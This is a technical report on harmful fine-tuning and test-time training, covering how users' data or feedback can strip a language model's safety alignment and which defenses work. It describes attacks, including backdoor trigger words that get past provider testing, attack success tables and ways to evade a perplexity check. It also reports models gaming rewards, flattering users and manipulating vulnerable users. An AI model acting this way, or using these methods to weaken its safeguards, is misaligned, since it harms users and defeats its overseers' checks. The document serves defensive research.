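# Defenses against harmful fine-tuning when models train on user inputs

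## How fine-tuning services differ from models that train on user inputs

Harmful fine-tuning is further training, malicious or accidental, that weakens a language model's safety alignment, the training that makes it refuse harmful requests while answering ordinary ones. Researchers first identified the problem in fine-tuning services, where a customer uploads a dataset and the provider trains and hosts a customized copy of its model. They designed most of the published defenses for these services. A model that trains on whatever its users type is also at risk, but its data arrives unvetted, in real time and often from many people.

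A language model is a very large set of numbers, its weights, which turn a text into probabilities for the next token (a word or a piece of one). Training changes the weights so as to lower a loss, a number that is high when the model gives low probability to the text in the training examples. A gradient step is one such change. The training software computes, for each weight, the direction of change that lowers the loss on a small batch of examples, and moves the weight slightly that way. With weights $\theta$, loss $L$ and a step size $\eta$ (the learning rate), the step is

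$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$$

Safety alignment comes from the same kind of training. After a model has trained on a large body of text, its developer trains it further on instructions paired with good answers, and then usually on human judgments of the model's answers. Some of this material pairs a harmful request with a refusal. Later gradient steps can reverse the weight changes this training produces.

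Many services keep the original weights fixed and train a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights. Where the model has a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a typical adapter adds the product of two thin matrices, 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, which together contain about 0.4% as many numbers. An adapter takes little storage and is easy to detach, so a provider can keep one per customer (or, in principle, one per user).

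The first demonstrations of harmful fine-tuning date from October 2023. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10 harmful examples through OpenAI's fine-tuning service for less than $0.20. The share of harmful test instructions whose responses received the worst possible rating rose from 1.8% to 88.8%. On the open model Llama-2-7b-Chat, the same attack took five gradient steps and raised that share from 0.3% to 50.0%. Training on harmless data also made GPT-3.5 Turbo less safe. One pass through Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers, raised its share from 5.5% to 31.8%.

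### The threat model and its measures

*Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) sets out the threat model that most later work follows. It has three stages. In the alignment stage, the provider trains the model to refuse harmful requests. In the user fine-tuning stage, it trains the aligned model on the customer's data. The third stage, after fine-tuning, covers what the provider does to the finished copy before or during its use. The customer controls only the uploaded data. The provider controls the training algorithm and its settings, may filter or alter the data, and holds two datasets, one of harmful questions with safe answers and one of harmful questions with harmful answers. The second dataset must not overlap with the attacker's data, because a defense's success against examples it has already used would prove little.

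A fine-tuning customer may collect harmful text by accident and have no way to find it. Huang and colleagues consider this the more common case, but they also describe a customer who deliberately poisons a model to frame the provider, whose servers then deliver the harmful answers.

Huang and colleagues give two reasons why providers don't repeat safety alignment after every fine-tuning job. Alignment datasets are usually large, so repeating the training for each customer costs too much, and the extra training may spoil the customization the customer paid for.

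The usual measure of attack strength in this setting is the harmful ratio $p$, the share of harmful examples in the training data. *Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama-2-7B, with no defense, on 1,000 customer samples, most of them school mathematics problems. A moderation model then flagged 2.05% of the answers to harmful prompts at $p = 0$, 10.68% at $p = 0.05$, and 27.85% at $p = 0.25$. Accuracy on the mathematics fell only from 12.23% to 10.53%, so a customer who checked only task accuracy would hardly notice.

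That 2.05% is in tension with the Alpaca result, since both come from training data without harmful examples. The two experiments differ in model, learning rate and judge, so they can't be compared exactly. Still, mathematics problems are a narrow kind of benign data, and what people type into a chatbot probably looks more like Alpaca. A low $p$ is therefore less reassuring for live user data than it would seem from the mathematics experiment alone.

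The ratio also doesn't measure the amount of data. When Nguyen and colleagues held $p$ at 20% and increased the number of samples, safety got worse. This matters for models that train on user inputs because the stream of inputs has no final size.

The main measure of damage is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that the model fulfills. Some papers report a similar "harmful score". Huang and colleagues point out that methods for calculating these measures differ. Some teams count the answers that a moderation model flags, others ask GPT-4 to rate answers from 1 to 5, and others search answers for fixed strings. Figures from different papers therefore can't be ranked together. In the percentages above, Qi and colleagues count only answers with the top rating of 5.

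A model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero, so ASR should be paired with a measure of usefulness. Most of this literature uses accuracy on the customer's task, which catches a model that has stopped working but can easily miss over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. For example, a model can classify the sentiment of film reviews accurately and still refuse to tell a parent which household cleaners are poisonous. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats both over-refusal and compliance with harmful requests as "safety alignment drift". That framing is better for a general assistant because there is no single customer task on which to measure accuracy.

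Providers commonly begin by screening uploads for harmful content. Beyond the screen, four families of defense matter here:

- At the alignment stage, the provider can train the model so that later harmful updates do less damage.
- During fine-tuning, replay mixes stored examples of safe behavior into the new data.
- Also during fine-tuning, the provider can freeze or restrict the safety-critical parameters, the weights whose removal or change most damages refusal of harmful requests.
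- After fine-tuning, post-hoc realignment edits or retrains the finished model to restore its safety.

Li and colleagues tested attacks from one phase of a fine-tuning job against defenses from another and found that defenses confined to a single phase rarely generalized. This is a reason not to rely on one family of defenses, but they only studied fine-tuning jobs with a beginning and an end, so it is unclear whether the result holds under continuous training.

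### Five premises of the upload setting

To use OpenAI's fine-tuning service, a customer builds a file of at least 10 example conversations, uploads it, starts a job that may take minutes or hours, and then evaluates the result, according to the *Supervised fine-tuning* guide. OpenAI is phasing out the service. According to its *Deprecations* page, the service closed on May 7, 2026 to organizations that had never used it, and even active customers can start no new jobs from January 6, 2027. Tuned models keep running until their base models are retired. The defenses rely heavily on five features of the fine-tuning routine.

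1. The whole dataset is available before training. The provider can scan every example, compare examples with one another and reject the file. Microsoft has described such a check for its Azure cloud: if the training data contains harmful content above a set severity, the job fails and the customer receives a list of the categories.

2. One accountable customer supplies the data. A finished job at OpenAI carries an organization's identifier, so the provider knows whom to question, refuse or ban.

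3. The harmful share and the number of training steps are bounded. In the experiments of Nguyen and colleagues, $p$ stops at 0.25, and 20 passes through 1,000 samples in batches of 16 come to roughly 1,250 gradient steps. The bound on steps is real, since every job ends. The bound on the share is more a habit of researchers than a fact about customers: all 10 examples in the cheapest attack by Qi and colleagues were harmful.

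4. The trained copy serves only that customer. The customer may of course put a public application in front of it, and then strangers meet the damaged model. But the provider's base model and every other customer's copy stay as they were.

5. There is a pause between training and use. Microsoft uses it to test the tuned model for harmful responses before the customer can deploy it. OpenAI keeps the checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from the last three passes through the data, so that a customer can go back to an earlier one.

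The pause gives the provider a chance to catch a harmful model, but a clever attacker can still evade detection. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful examples whose instructions ended in three "magic words", together with 100 refusals of harmful instructions without those words. The resulting model's harmfulness rate was 4.2% on ordinary test prompts, close to that of the original model, but 63.3% when the magic words were added. A provider that didn't know the words would probably have approved the model.

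### Three kinds of update from user inputs

"Training on user inputs" covers several different designs. The three below are test cases, not particular products. All three change the model's weights, so they exclude assistants that only store notes about a user and paste them into later prompts.

A per-request update is a weight change that the system makes for one request and discards after answering. For example, a contract assistant might take a few gradient steps on a 300-page lease, answer the tenant's question and then restore its old weights. Changing the weights on an input before answering is called test-time training.

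A personal update accumulates over one user's sessions and serves only that user. An email assistant might keep a LoRA adapter for each subscriber and train it every night on the drafts the subscriber corrected that day. After a year, the adapter is the product of hundreds of small training runs, none of which looked significant on its own.

A shared update is trained on data from many users and changes the model for all of them. For example, the operator of a public chatbot with one set of weights might retrain it every hour on the latest conversations and users' ratings.

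The table sets the three kinds against the five premises. Its entries follow from the definitions. They are not experimental results.

| Premise | Per-request update | Personal update | Shared update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole dataset available before training | Holds for the one input, which has only just arrived | Breaks: data keeps coming | Breaks: data keeps coming |
| One accountable customer | Mostly holds, though the user may paste a stranger's text | Mostly holds, with the same exception | Breaks |
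| Bounded harmful share and number of steps | Steps bounded; share can be 100% | Breaks on both counts | Steps unbounded; share unknown |
| Copy serves only the person who supplied the data | Holds | Holds | Breaks |
| Pause between training and use | Breaks | Depends on the schedule | Depends on the schedule |

Per-request updates break the fewest of the defenses' assumptions, and discarding the updated weights limits how far any harm can spread. But the user is waiting for a response, so a defense that needs an hour of testing after training is useless here, however well it works on uploaded datasets. Even a few training steps could matter, since five were enough to damage Llama-2's safety. Those five steps trained every weight on purely harmful question-and-answer pairs, which is very different from training on a lease. But Qi and colleagues also found, when they trained on Alpaca, that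 higher learning rates and smaller batches generally did more damage, and an update on one message uses the smallest possible batch.

Updates to a user's personal adapter are risky because small changes accumulate. Each night's training may pass every test the provider runs, even as the adapter drifts over a year. Only the user who steers the adapter receives its answers, which limits harm to others but doesn't stop a user who wants a compliant model for harmful purposes.

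Shared updates can break all five premises, and they let one person's data affect other people. Dilution reduces the risk, since a few hostile users among millions contribute only a small share $p$ of the data. How much this helps depends on the number of harmful examples an attack needs, as well as on their share.

Some of these differences depend on how the provider chooses to train. A provider could, for example, collect a week of conversations, screen them, train on them once, and test the new model before release, as a fine-tuning service can. This would also limit each training run. But there would still be no single customer to hold accountable, the effects of successive runs would accumulate, and all users would get the same weights.

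### Why an input is not yet a training example

An example uploaded to a fine-tuning service contains a prompt and the answer the customer wants, whereas a user's message to a chatbot, such as a question about how to break into a neighbor's house, usually contains only the prompt. To train on the message, the provider must choose a loss, and that choice determines what the user can influence.

If the loss is next-word prediction on the input, the model trains on the message $x$ itself:

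$$L = -\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t};\, \theta)$$

Each token $x_t$ that the user typed is a training target, so the user controls the targets completely. But training on a harmful question alone only makes such questions more probable, because the text contains no example of a compliant answer. A user who understands this can type the question and a compliant answer together, and the model then trains on much the same material as an uploaded harmful example.

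Imitation of an answer is the loss that fine-tuning services use by default. Qi and colleagues write it, for system prompts $s_i$ (the operator's standing instructions), user inputs $u_i$ and target answers $a_i$, as

$$\min_{\Delta\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p(a_i \mid [s_i, u_i];\, \theta + \Delta\theta)$$

where $\Delta\theta$ is the change to the weights. Only the answer is a target, and the user's words merely set the conditions under which the model must produce it. In an upload the customer writes both parts. In a chat the provider has to get the answer from somewhere. If it takes the model's own reply, and the model refused to help with the burglary, the gradient step makes refusal more likely, and the harmful request has done no harm. If it takes the user's corrected version of the reply, the user has regained the full power of an uploader.

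The remaining option is to train on rewards. Something scores the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. OpenAI lets customers choose among supervised training, direct preference optimization (which learns from pairs of a better and a worse answer) and reinforcement. For reinforcement jobs, the customer also defines a grader that scores the model's behavior, according to OpenAI's *Model optimization* guide. In a chatbot with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, the users collectively are part of the grader. They can't dictate the answer's wording, but they can reward compliance with the burglar and punish refusal. Control over the scores can be enough to remove safety alignment. Huang and colleagues' survey includes an attack that did so with reversed preference data, in which training favors the worse answer of each pair.

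The choice of loss affects the defenses as well as the attacks. A provider's safety data usually consists of questions paired with answers, which suits imitation. The weighting scheme of Nguyen and colleagues, for instance, compares the probability of the training answer with that of a standard refusal and gives suspicious examples less influence. When the loss covers only the user's words, there is no separate answer to compare, and the provider would need another way to judge whether the text is safe to train on.

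## Weight updates made while answering a single request

Telling a chatbot that it did a good job normally has no effect on its weights, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains. Test-time training does change them. The simplest version, a per-request update, has five steps:

1. The system keeps the original weights $\theta_0$ and makes a working copy. To save memory, it can attach a blank LoRA adapter and train only that.
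2. It computes a loss on the input $x$, often the next-word prediction loss.
3. It takes a handful of gradient steps, $K$ in all.
4. It generates the answer with the updated weights $\theta_K$.
5. It deletes the copy or the adapter, so the next request starts from $\theta_0$ again.

The developer aligned and tested $\theta_0$, but the user gets answers from $\theta_K$.

### Current methods

The practice of updating a model's weights while it is in use predates chatbots, and an early name for it was *dynamic evaluation*. *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026) traces it to work by Krause and colleagues, who adapted all the weights of an earlier language model to the text it was being tested on. The paper repeats the measurement on current open models with 1.7 to 27 billion parameters.

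In 2024, MIT researchers used test-time training for visual logic puzzles. According to The Decoder's *MIT's test-time training makes AI language models better at solving hard puzzles*, they trained a separate LoRA adapter on the few solved examples that came with each puzzle. With this method, an 8-billion-parameter model was up to six times as accurate as with ordinary fine-tuning.

Other methods use the weights as memory for long documents. A standard model compares each new token with all earlier ones, which becomes slow when the input is as long as a book. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, let the model see only the last 8,000 or so tokens directly and store the rest in its weights. It reads the input in batches of $b$ tokens (about 1,000) and takes one gradient step per batch:

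$$W \leftarrow W - \frac{\eta}{b} \sum_{t \in B} \nabla \ell_t(W)$$

Here $B$ is the current batch, $\ell_t$ is the loss on token $t$, and $W$ is the set of weights that change. An input of 128,000 tokens therefore takes about 128 steps. At that length, the 3-billion-parameter model ran 2.7 times as fast as one with full attention. Only some layers in the last quarter of the network change, and each block that changes also contains a fixed layer to protect what the model learned before. It is not yet known whether such a layer also protects refusals. Once an answer fills a batch, the model trains on that batch too, so a long harmful answer would become training data for its own continuation.

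Several papers from 2026 confine the updates to a small set of "fast weights". *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) explains that the reason is that taking gradient steps on the whole prompt requires a lot of computation for large models, is hard to run in parallel and changes much of the network. In *In-Place Test-Time Training* (2026) and the newer *Select-TTT* (2026), the fast weights form a small network that learns to link one internal representation of a token (its key) to another (its value). The other, "slow" parameters stay fixed while the model answers. *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026) describes them as learning beforehand how to build the fast weights' update and use the result.

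Ordinary training lowers the loss at the starting weights, although the model will make its predictions after further updates. Tandon and colleagues instead trained the starting weights to give a low loss after those updates, which made test-time training far more effective in their small-scale demonstration. Safety alignment usually has the same mismatch, because developers train refusals into $\theta_0$ without checking that they survive the steps to $\theta_K$.

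### How a few steps affect refusals

In *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) tested whether refusals survive test-time training in seven open chat models, using 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public test set. For each request, they trained the model for one, two, five or ten steps, generated ten answers and restored the original weights. They counted an attack as successful if at least one of the ten answers was harmful. This gives higher success rates than scoring single answers, but it suits chatbots because users can ask again.

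They compared three kinds of training data: the plain request, a few harmful examples supplied by the user, and the beginning of a compliant answer to the request. The table gives the share of requests that succeeded with LoRA, using the number of steps that produced the highest figure for each model.

| Model | No update | Plain request | User's examples | Target answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 10% | 8% | 96% | 90% |
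| Llama3 8B | 2% | 22% | 98% | 88% |
| Llama3 70B | 4% | 8% | 94% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8% | 26% | 100% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2% | 38% | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0% | 16% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2% | 2% | 78% | 96% |
| Average | 4% | 17% | 95% | 93% |

The plain-request column is the most relevant to chatbots, since the user only makes a request. Its average of 17% probably overestimates the result for a real service, which would have to fix the number of steps in advance. With the number of steps fixed, the figures published by Antonelli and colleagues average 13% after one step, 10% after two, 7% after five and 6% after ten. Picking the highest of four noisy measurements also inflates the result somewhat, but noise can't explain a rise from 2% to 38%.

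More steps did less damage, but the learning rate also differed, because Antonelli and colleagues tuned the settings separately for each number of steps. They tuned them on the target-answer attack and reused them for the other two attacks. A provider would choose settings that improve ordinary answers, which could make the effect on refusals smaller or larger.

The attack success rate on plain requests barely changed for the two largest models, but this is weak evidence that size protects a model. Antonelli and colleagues didn't tune the settings separately for these models. On another test set, with 48 requests about weapons and illegal drugs, the success rate against Qwen3 32B rose from 10% to 25%. When the training data included examples or a target answer, attacks succeeded almost as often against both large models as against the small ones.

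No commercial service offered test-time training, so Antonelli and colleagues used Tinker, a commercial fine-tuning service, to imitate it on Qwen3 8B and GPT-OSS 120B. Training on the plain request had no effect on either model after five or ten steps. For Qwen3 8B, this agrees with the local experiments, where the attack's success rate had fallen back to 2% at five steps. On GPT-OSS 120B, the success rate after ten steps was 100% with user-supplied examples and 98% with a target answer, and the attack cost less than $2.

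Why would training on a question change the answer at all, when the text contains no answer to imitate? Feng, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation or Poisoning?*, offer an explanation. Suppose the system takes one small step that makes the question $x$ more probable. To a first approximation, the log-probability of an answer $y$ then changes by

$$\eta\, \langle \nabla \log p_\theta(x),\; \nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x) \rangle$$

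This is positive when the weight changes that favor the question also favor the answer. Feng and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Hu and colleagues in which it was mostly non-negative for questions and answers that matched in meaning. A detailed harmful answer shares far more of its subject matter with the question than a stock refusal does. The step may therefore help the harmful answer more. This effect is conjecture, but it would explain how a question alone can do some damage.

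Antonelli and colleagues tested whether user-supplied examples could cause the same damage without training, by placing them in the conversation and leaving the weights unchanged. Five of the seven models refused every request, and the average attack success rate was 11%, compared with 95% after five steps of training. So a provider takes a much smaller risk by letting users show examples to a model than by training the model on them.

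Antonelli and colleagues also report that refusals of harmless requests fell as the number of steps grew, but their figures for Qwen3 8B show a rise first. After one LoRA step on harmful examples, 61% of the model's answers to harmless requests were refusals, up from 13%. After a second step, 2.5% were. A service that took a single step could therefore refuse many harmless requests while also complying with harmful ones.

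### Broken answers that count as harmful

Heavy training on one short text can break a model's output. The model may repeat an affirmative opening without giving instructions, or produce a string of meaningless words. These answers are useless to an attacker, but a safety judge (usually another language model) may still label them unsafe because they begin as if the model were complying.

Antonelli and colleagues added 50 broken answers to 300 that people had already labeled. The judge called all 50 unsafe, and its accuracy fell from 91% to 78%. They describe this as an overestimate of ASR by up to 13 percentage points, but the size of the drop depends on how many broken answers they chose to add. The error in a real experiment could be negligible or much larger, depending on how often training breaks the model.

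They then tried two ways to detect broken answers. Fixed rules for repetition, echoes of the prompt and similar faults caught 45 of the 50. A language model told to judge only whether an answer was well formed caught all 50, although its first version also rejected genuine answers that were cut off at 150 tokens in the test set. A corrected version was 92.3% accurate.

All the attack figures above count broken answers as safe. That is right for measuring harm, but it gives a perfect safety score to a model that produces only gibberish. An evaluation of test-time training should therefore report the share of broken answers separately.

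### Updates driven by rewards

Some test-time methods train the model on its own attempts at a problem. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to a single problem, updating the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. This requires a way to score the attempts. When no score is available, test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) has the model answer the same question many times, then gives a reward of 1 to each answer that matches the most common one and 0 to the rest.

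*Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Khattar, Rashid and colleagues, 2026) studies how such training affects safety in five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The updates accumulated over 250 or more training steps, so the experiment is closer to a personal or shared update than to one discarded after each answer. Training on competition mathematics alone left the attack success rate (ASR) almost unchanged in nearly every test.

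They then added three jailbreaks (harmful requests phrased to get around refusals) for every five mathematics problems, or $p = 0.375$. In most cases ASR fell. For Qwen2.5 1.5B on one set of jailbreaks, it dropped from 22% to 10%, because the model already refused most of them and the vote rewarded refusal. With jailbreaks that already worked 82% of the time, the same model's ASR rose to 94%.

Khattar and colleagues conclude that voting strengthens whichever behavior is already dominant, but their own results don't quite fit. Qwen2.5 0.5B started at an ASR of 74% on the same jailbreaks that raised the 1.5B model's ASR, and it ended at 0%. This is probably because the system, as they describe elsewhere, used the last token of each answer as its vote. Refusals tend to end alike, whereas harmful answers end in many ways, so refusals can win the vote even when they are a minority. A provider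 that compared answers by meaning might lose this accidental safety benefit.

Harmless data was a bigger problem. When Khattar and colleagues replaced the jailbreaks with 50 ordinary instructions, ASR rose by between 2 and 16 percentage points in all five models. The vote rewarded following instructions, and the models apparently became more willing to follow harmful ones too. Qi and colleagues found similar damage after training on Alpaca, where the harmful ratio was also zero.

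Adding either kind of data also made the models worse at mathematics than TTRL on mathematics alone. Llama 3.2 3B reached 31.5% with mathematics alone, but 18.1% with one set of jailbreaks added and 16.9% with ordinary instructions added. Khattar and colleagues left out a common safeguard in reinforcement learning, a penalty for drifting away from the original model, so training with one might do less damage.

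One simple filter gave no reward unless the winning answer was a number. In the example shown, it stopped jailbreaks sent as separate messages from influencing the training. It failed when a single message combined a harmful request with a mathematics problem, because the answer could still end in a number. A filter on the reward can't separate the harmful content from the mathematics when one answer contains both.

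### Checking each update for a fall in perplexity

Antonelli and colleagues also propose a defense that inspects the updated weights instead of the training data. It relies on perplexity, a measure of how surprised a model is by a text. For an answer $t$ of $n$ tokens to a question $q$, it is

$$\mathrm{PPL}_\theta(t \mid q) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(t_j \mid q, t_{<j})\right)$$

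A perplexity of 20 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. An update that weakens refusals should lower the model's perplexity on harmful answers.

The provider keeps a private set of 100 harmful questions with the beginnings of compliant answers. After each update it computes the fall in perplexity for every pair,

$$D_i = \mathrm{PPL}_{\theta}(t_i \mid q_i) - \mathrm{PPL}_{\theta'}(t_i \mid q_i)$$

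where $\theta'$ are the updated weights, and divides the average fall by its standard deviation. The result is Cohen's $d$:

$$d = \frac{\bar{D}}{s_D}$$

The provider flags the update if $d$ exceeds a threshold, which was 0.77 for Qwen3 8B. An average fall of 9 gives $d = 0.9$ if the standard deviation is 10, so the update is flagged, but only $d = 0.3$ if the standard deviation is 30. The check is therefore sensitive to a consistent change across the whole private set, but can miss a large change in a few of its answers.

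Antonelli and colleagues tested the check on four models. They set each threshold on half of the test cases and measured performance on the other half. The check caught every harmful update and flagged at most 2% of the harmless ones. Each model had only about 50 cases of each kind, so 2% is one false alarm.

All these updates used five steps on examples supplied by the user, harmful or harmless. Antonelli and colleagues didn't test the check on updates from a plain request, the usual case in a chatbot, or against users who adapt to the check. They expect that an attacker could evade it by learning or guessing the private set, or by adding a suitable term to the training loss. A user who can only type messages can't directly change the loss, so keeping the private set secret is the more pressing concern.

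The check adds relatively little computation for long inputs but a considerable amount for short ones. The original model's perplexities never change, so the provider can compute them once and store them. If a question and its answer come to about 50 tokens, the updated model must read 5,000 tokens per request, which is very little compared with a 300-page lease but far more than a one-line question. The provider can process the pairs in parallel, and could even run the check while the model writes its answer, as long as it withholds the answer until the check finishes. A defense that builds resistance into the weights beforehand, as Vaccine and Booster attempt to do, would not add this delay.

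False alarms needn't do much harm either. At a false-alarm rate of 2%, a service with a million harmless requests would flag 20,000 of them. Since the original weights are still available, it could answer those requests without the update, and most users would notice little difference. A system like that of Tandon and colleagues is an exception because it keeps most of a long document in its updated weights. Without the update, it could use only the last few pages to answer.

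### Updates that last longer than one request

Many newer methods keep what they learn. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey that counted 87 papers on test-time training, describes variants that turn a model's reasoning into small, lasting memories and others that periodically move recent experience into the long-term weights during a "sleep" phase.

Feng and colleagues tested the perplexity check on a system that trained an adapter on each user message and kept it until the session ended, which is a short version of a personal update. Across four models, these updates raised ASR for single answers by an average of 13 percentage points, compared with the same user messages and no updates. On Qwen3 8B, the check flagged none of 100 attack sessions, 73 of which succeeded, and recalibrating the threshold didn't help.

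They also tested a version that compared the weights before and after each message. With the published threshold, it flagged 80% of the attack sessions and 81% of 400 ordinary ones, so it could not distinguish between them. A filter that screened the messages themselves flagged every attack session before its final request.

Feng and colleagues attribute the failure to how narrow the damage was. Without the conversation history, the updated model complied with 8% of the final requests from its own sessions but only about 2% of those from other sessions, compared with 1% before any updates. Perplexity therefore didn't fall consistently across 100 answers on various subjects. The updates that Antonelli and colleagues detected had a much broader effect. In a related experiment, training on examples from one category of harm usually made the model comply with requests from the other categories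 too.

Persistence may not be the cause, however, because Feng and colleagues trained on the user's messages alone, whereas the successful test used examples that included the beginnings of answers. If prompt-only training generally produces narrow damage, the check would also miss it within a single request. Running the check on the plain-request updates of Antonelli and colleagues would settle this with fairly little effort.

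For a personal adapter that trains every night, the provider could use a much larger private test set and score each subject separately, which might catch damage confined to a few subjects. The provider should compare each new version with the original model as well as the previous night's version, since it could otherwise miss small changes that add up over a year. It also needs an earlier version to restore if the adapter fails.

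When all users share one update, the check takes even less compute, because one test covers everyone. But an alarm would show only that the new weights are worse, not which messages were responsible, and the provider would have to hold back the update for every user. A missed attack would also reach every user. These are inferences from how the check works, since neither Antonelli and colleagues nor Feng and colleagues tested it on a model that learned from many users at once.

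## Training one shared model on many users

Several companies already train a shared model on its users' reactions. A reaction may be explicit, such as a thumbs-up, or implicit, such as accepting a line of suggested code. The provider turns each one into a number, the reward $R_i$, and pools the rewards of many users. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, $n$ answers $y_i$ to inputs $x_i$ then change the weights by

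$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R_i\,\nabla \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Training makes answers with positive rewards more likely and answers with negative rewards less likely. Each training step averages over many users' reactions, so one reaction normally has little effect, and nobody can tell from the new weights whose reactions mattered.

Some providers first train a reward model, a separate model that predicts how users would react to an answer. It can score answers no user has seen, which helps when few users leave ratings. Hostile users can also target the reward model, and anything that distorts it will distort the training that relies on it.

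### Systems that already learn from their users

The code editor Cursor has a feature called Tab that predicts a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate its reward with 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the user accepts with probability $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

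$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so the model should only make a suggestion when it has more than a 25% chance of acceptance. (The real reward is more complicated.) The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

This method needs fresh data, because the update formula assumes the answers came from the model being trained. After each update, Cursor has to release the new version to users to collect more data, and each cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours. A long pause for safety testing would slow down training. Jackson and colleagues describe no check before release. Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, so a faulty version that served everyone would answer roughly 25 to 33 million requests before the next one replaced it.

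Cursor later extended the method to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks, and announced this in March 2026, according to the tutorial site Daily Dose of Data Science. In the announcement, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues say Cursor can release a new version as often as every five hours. It collects billions of tokens of user interactions, converts them to rewards, updates all the weights and runs performance tests before release. In live comparisons, 2.28% more of the model's edits stayed in users' code. The announcement doesn't mention any test of whether Composer still refuses harmful requests.

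Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad rewards. Cursor had discarded examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so the model began issuing broken commands on tasks it would probably fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't be penalized for code it didn't write. Neither problem required a hostile user, and Cursor corrected both rewards.

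OpenAI updated ChatGPT much less often and tested each version more, but still released a bad one. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that reached all users on April 25, 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. In its first statement on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

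Before release, OpenAI had run automated tests, safety evaluations, hands-on testing by experts and a trial with a small number of users. Some experts felt that the model's behavior was "slightly off", but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery, and the trial users liked the model. The trial was a poor safeguard against flattery because it measured the same preferences that had helped cause it. OpenAI began to restore the previous version on April 28, which took about 24 hours. Cursor, on its fastest schedule, could release four more versions of Composer in that time.

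In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, a more detailed experiment from Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether users of the Meta AI chatbot would mark an answer with a heart. They then trained a 70-billion-parameter model on a weighted mix of this reward and separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. With weights of 0.7 for helpfulness, 0.3 for safety and 0.3 for hearts, the rate of hearts in a live trial rose by 28%, but helpfulness and safety scores fell. With too much weight on hearts, the model could also learn to end conversations with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

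The heart-based reward model sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals, since users seldom reward a refusal. This is the most worrying detail in the experiment for safety alignment, because it means ordinary users' feedback pushed against refusals. Han and colleagues tried to filter out the examples responsible, with only marginal success. They then left adversarial examples in the data and relied on the separate safety reward to compensate.

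| System | Feedback | Frequency of updates | Stated checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down, among other rewards | Five major updates in about a year | Automated, expert and safety tests; small user trial |
| Meta AI experiment | Hearts | No regular schedule; 1 to 2 days of training per version | Helpfulness and safety scores; live trial |
| Cursor Tab | Accepted and rejected suggestions | Every 1.5 to 2 hours | None |
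| Cursor Composer | Users' responses to its work | Up to every 5 hours | Performance tests |

### No single customer to question or ban

If a customer of a fine-tuning service uploads harmful data, the provider can close the account and delete the customized copy. When many users train one shared model, closing an account stops future contributions, but the effects of past ones remain in everyone's model. To remove them, the provider would have to return to an earlier version and repeat the later training without that person's data. It can do this only if it recorded which account supplied each example and kept the examples and the old weights.

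Identifying an account may not identify a person. Someone who wants more influence can open a hundred accounts, a tactic called a Sybil attack. The accounts can give similar ratings to different conversations, so that no single account looks unusual. Fake accounts are of little use against a fine-tuning service, where each one would damage only its own copy of the model.

### Damage from a few users' feedback

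Users' ratings can cause harm even when the users aren't hostile. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on positive and negative ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Only 2% of them rated encouragement positively. The model learned to encourage those users while still giving everyone else appropriate advice.

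The model could tell the groups apart because each conversation came with background on the user, which in the 2% of cases suggested a gullible or dependent person. Williams and colleagues report that other cues also worked. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity showed no difference between the trained model and the original, because the test prompts didn't contain the cues. Mixing in safety data did little to reduce the harmful behavior, and filtering out harmful conversations sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

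The main weakness of this experiment is that its users were simulated, and real users may not reward harmful advice so consistently. Later evidence from real users supports part of the result. Han and colleagues found that hearts and safety were negatively correlated, and OpenAI concluded that ratings can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI also saw cases where ChatGPT's memory of a user made flattery worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. These findings don't show whether real feedback would teach a model to single out vulnerable people.

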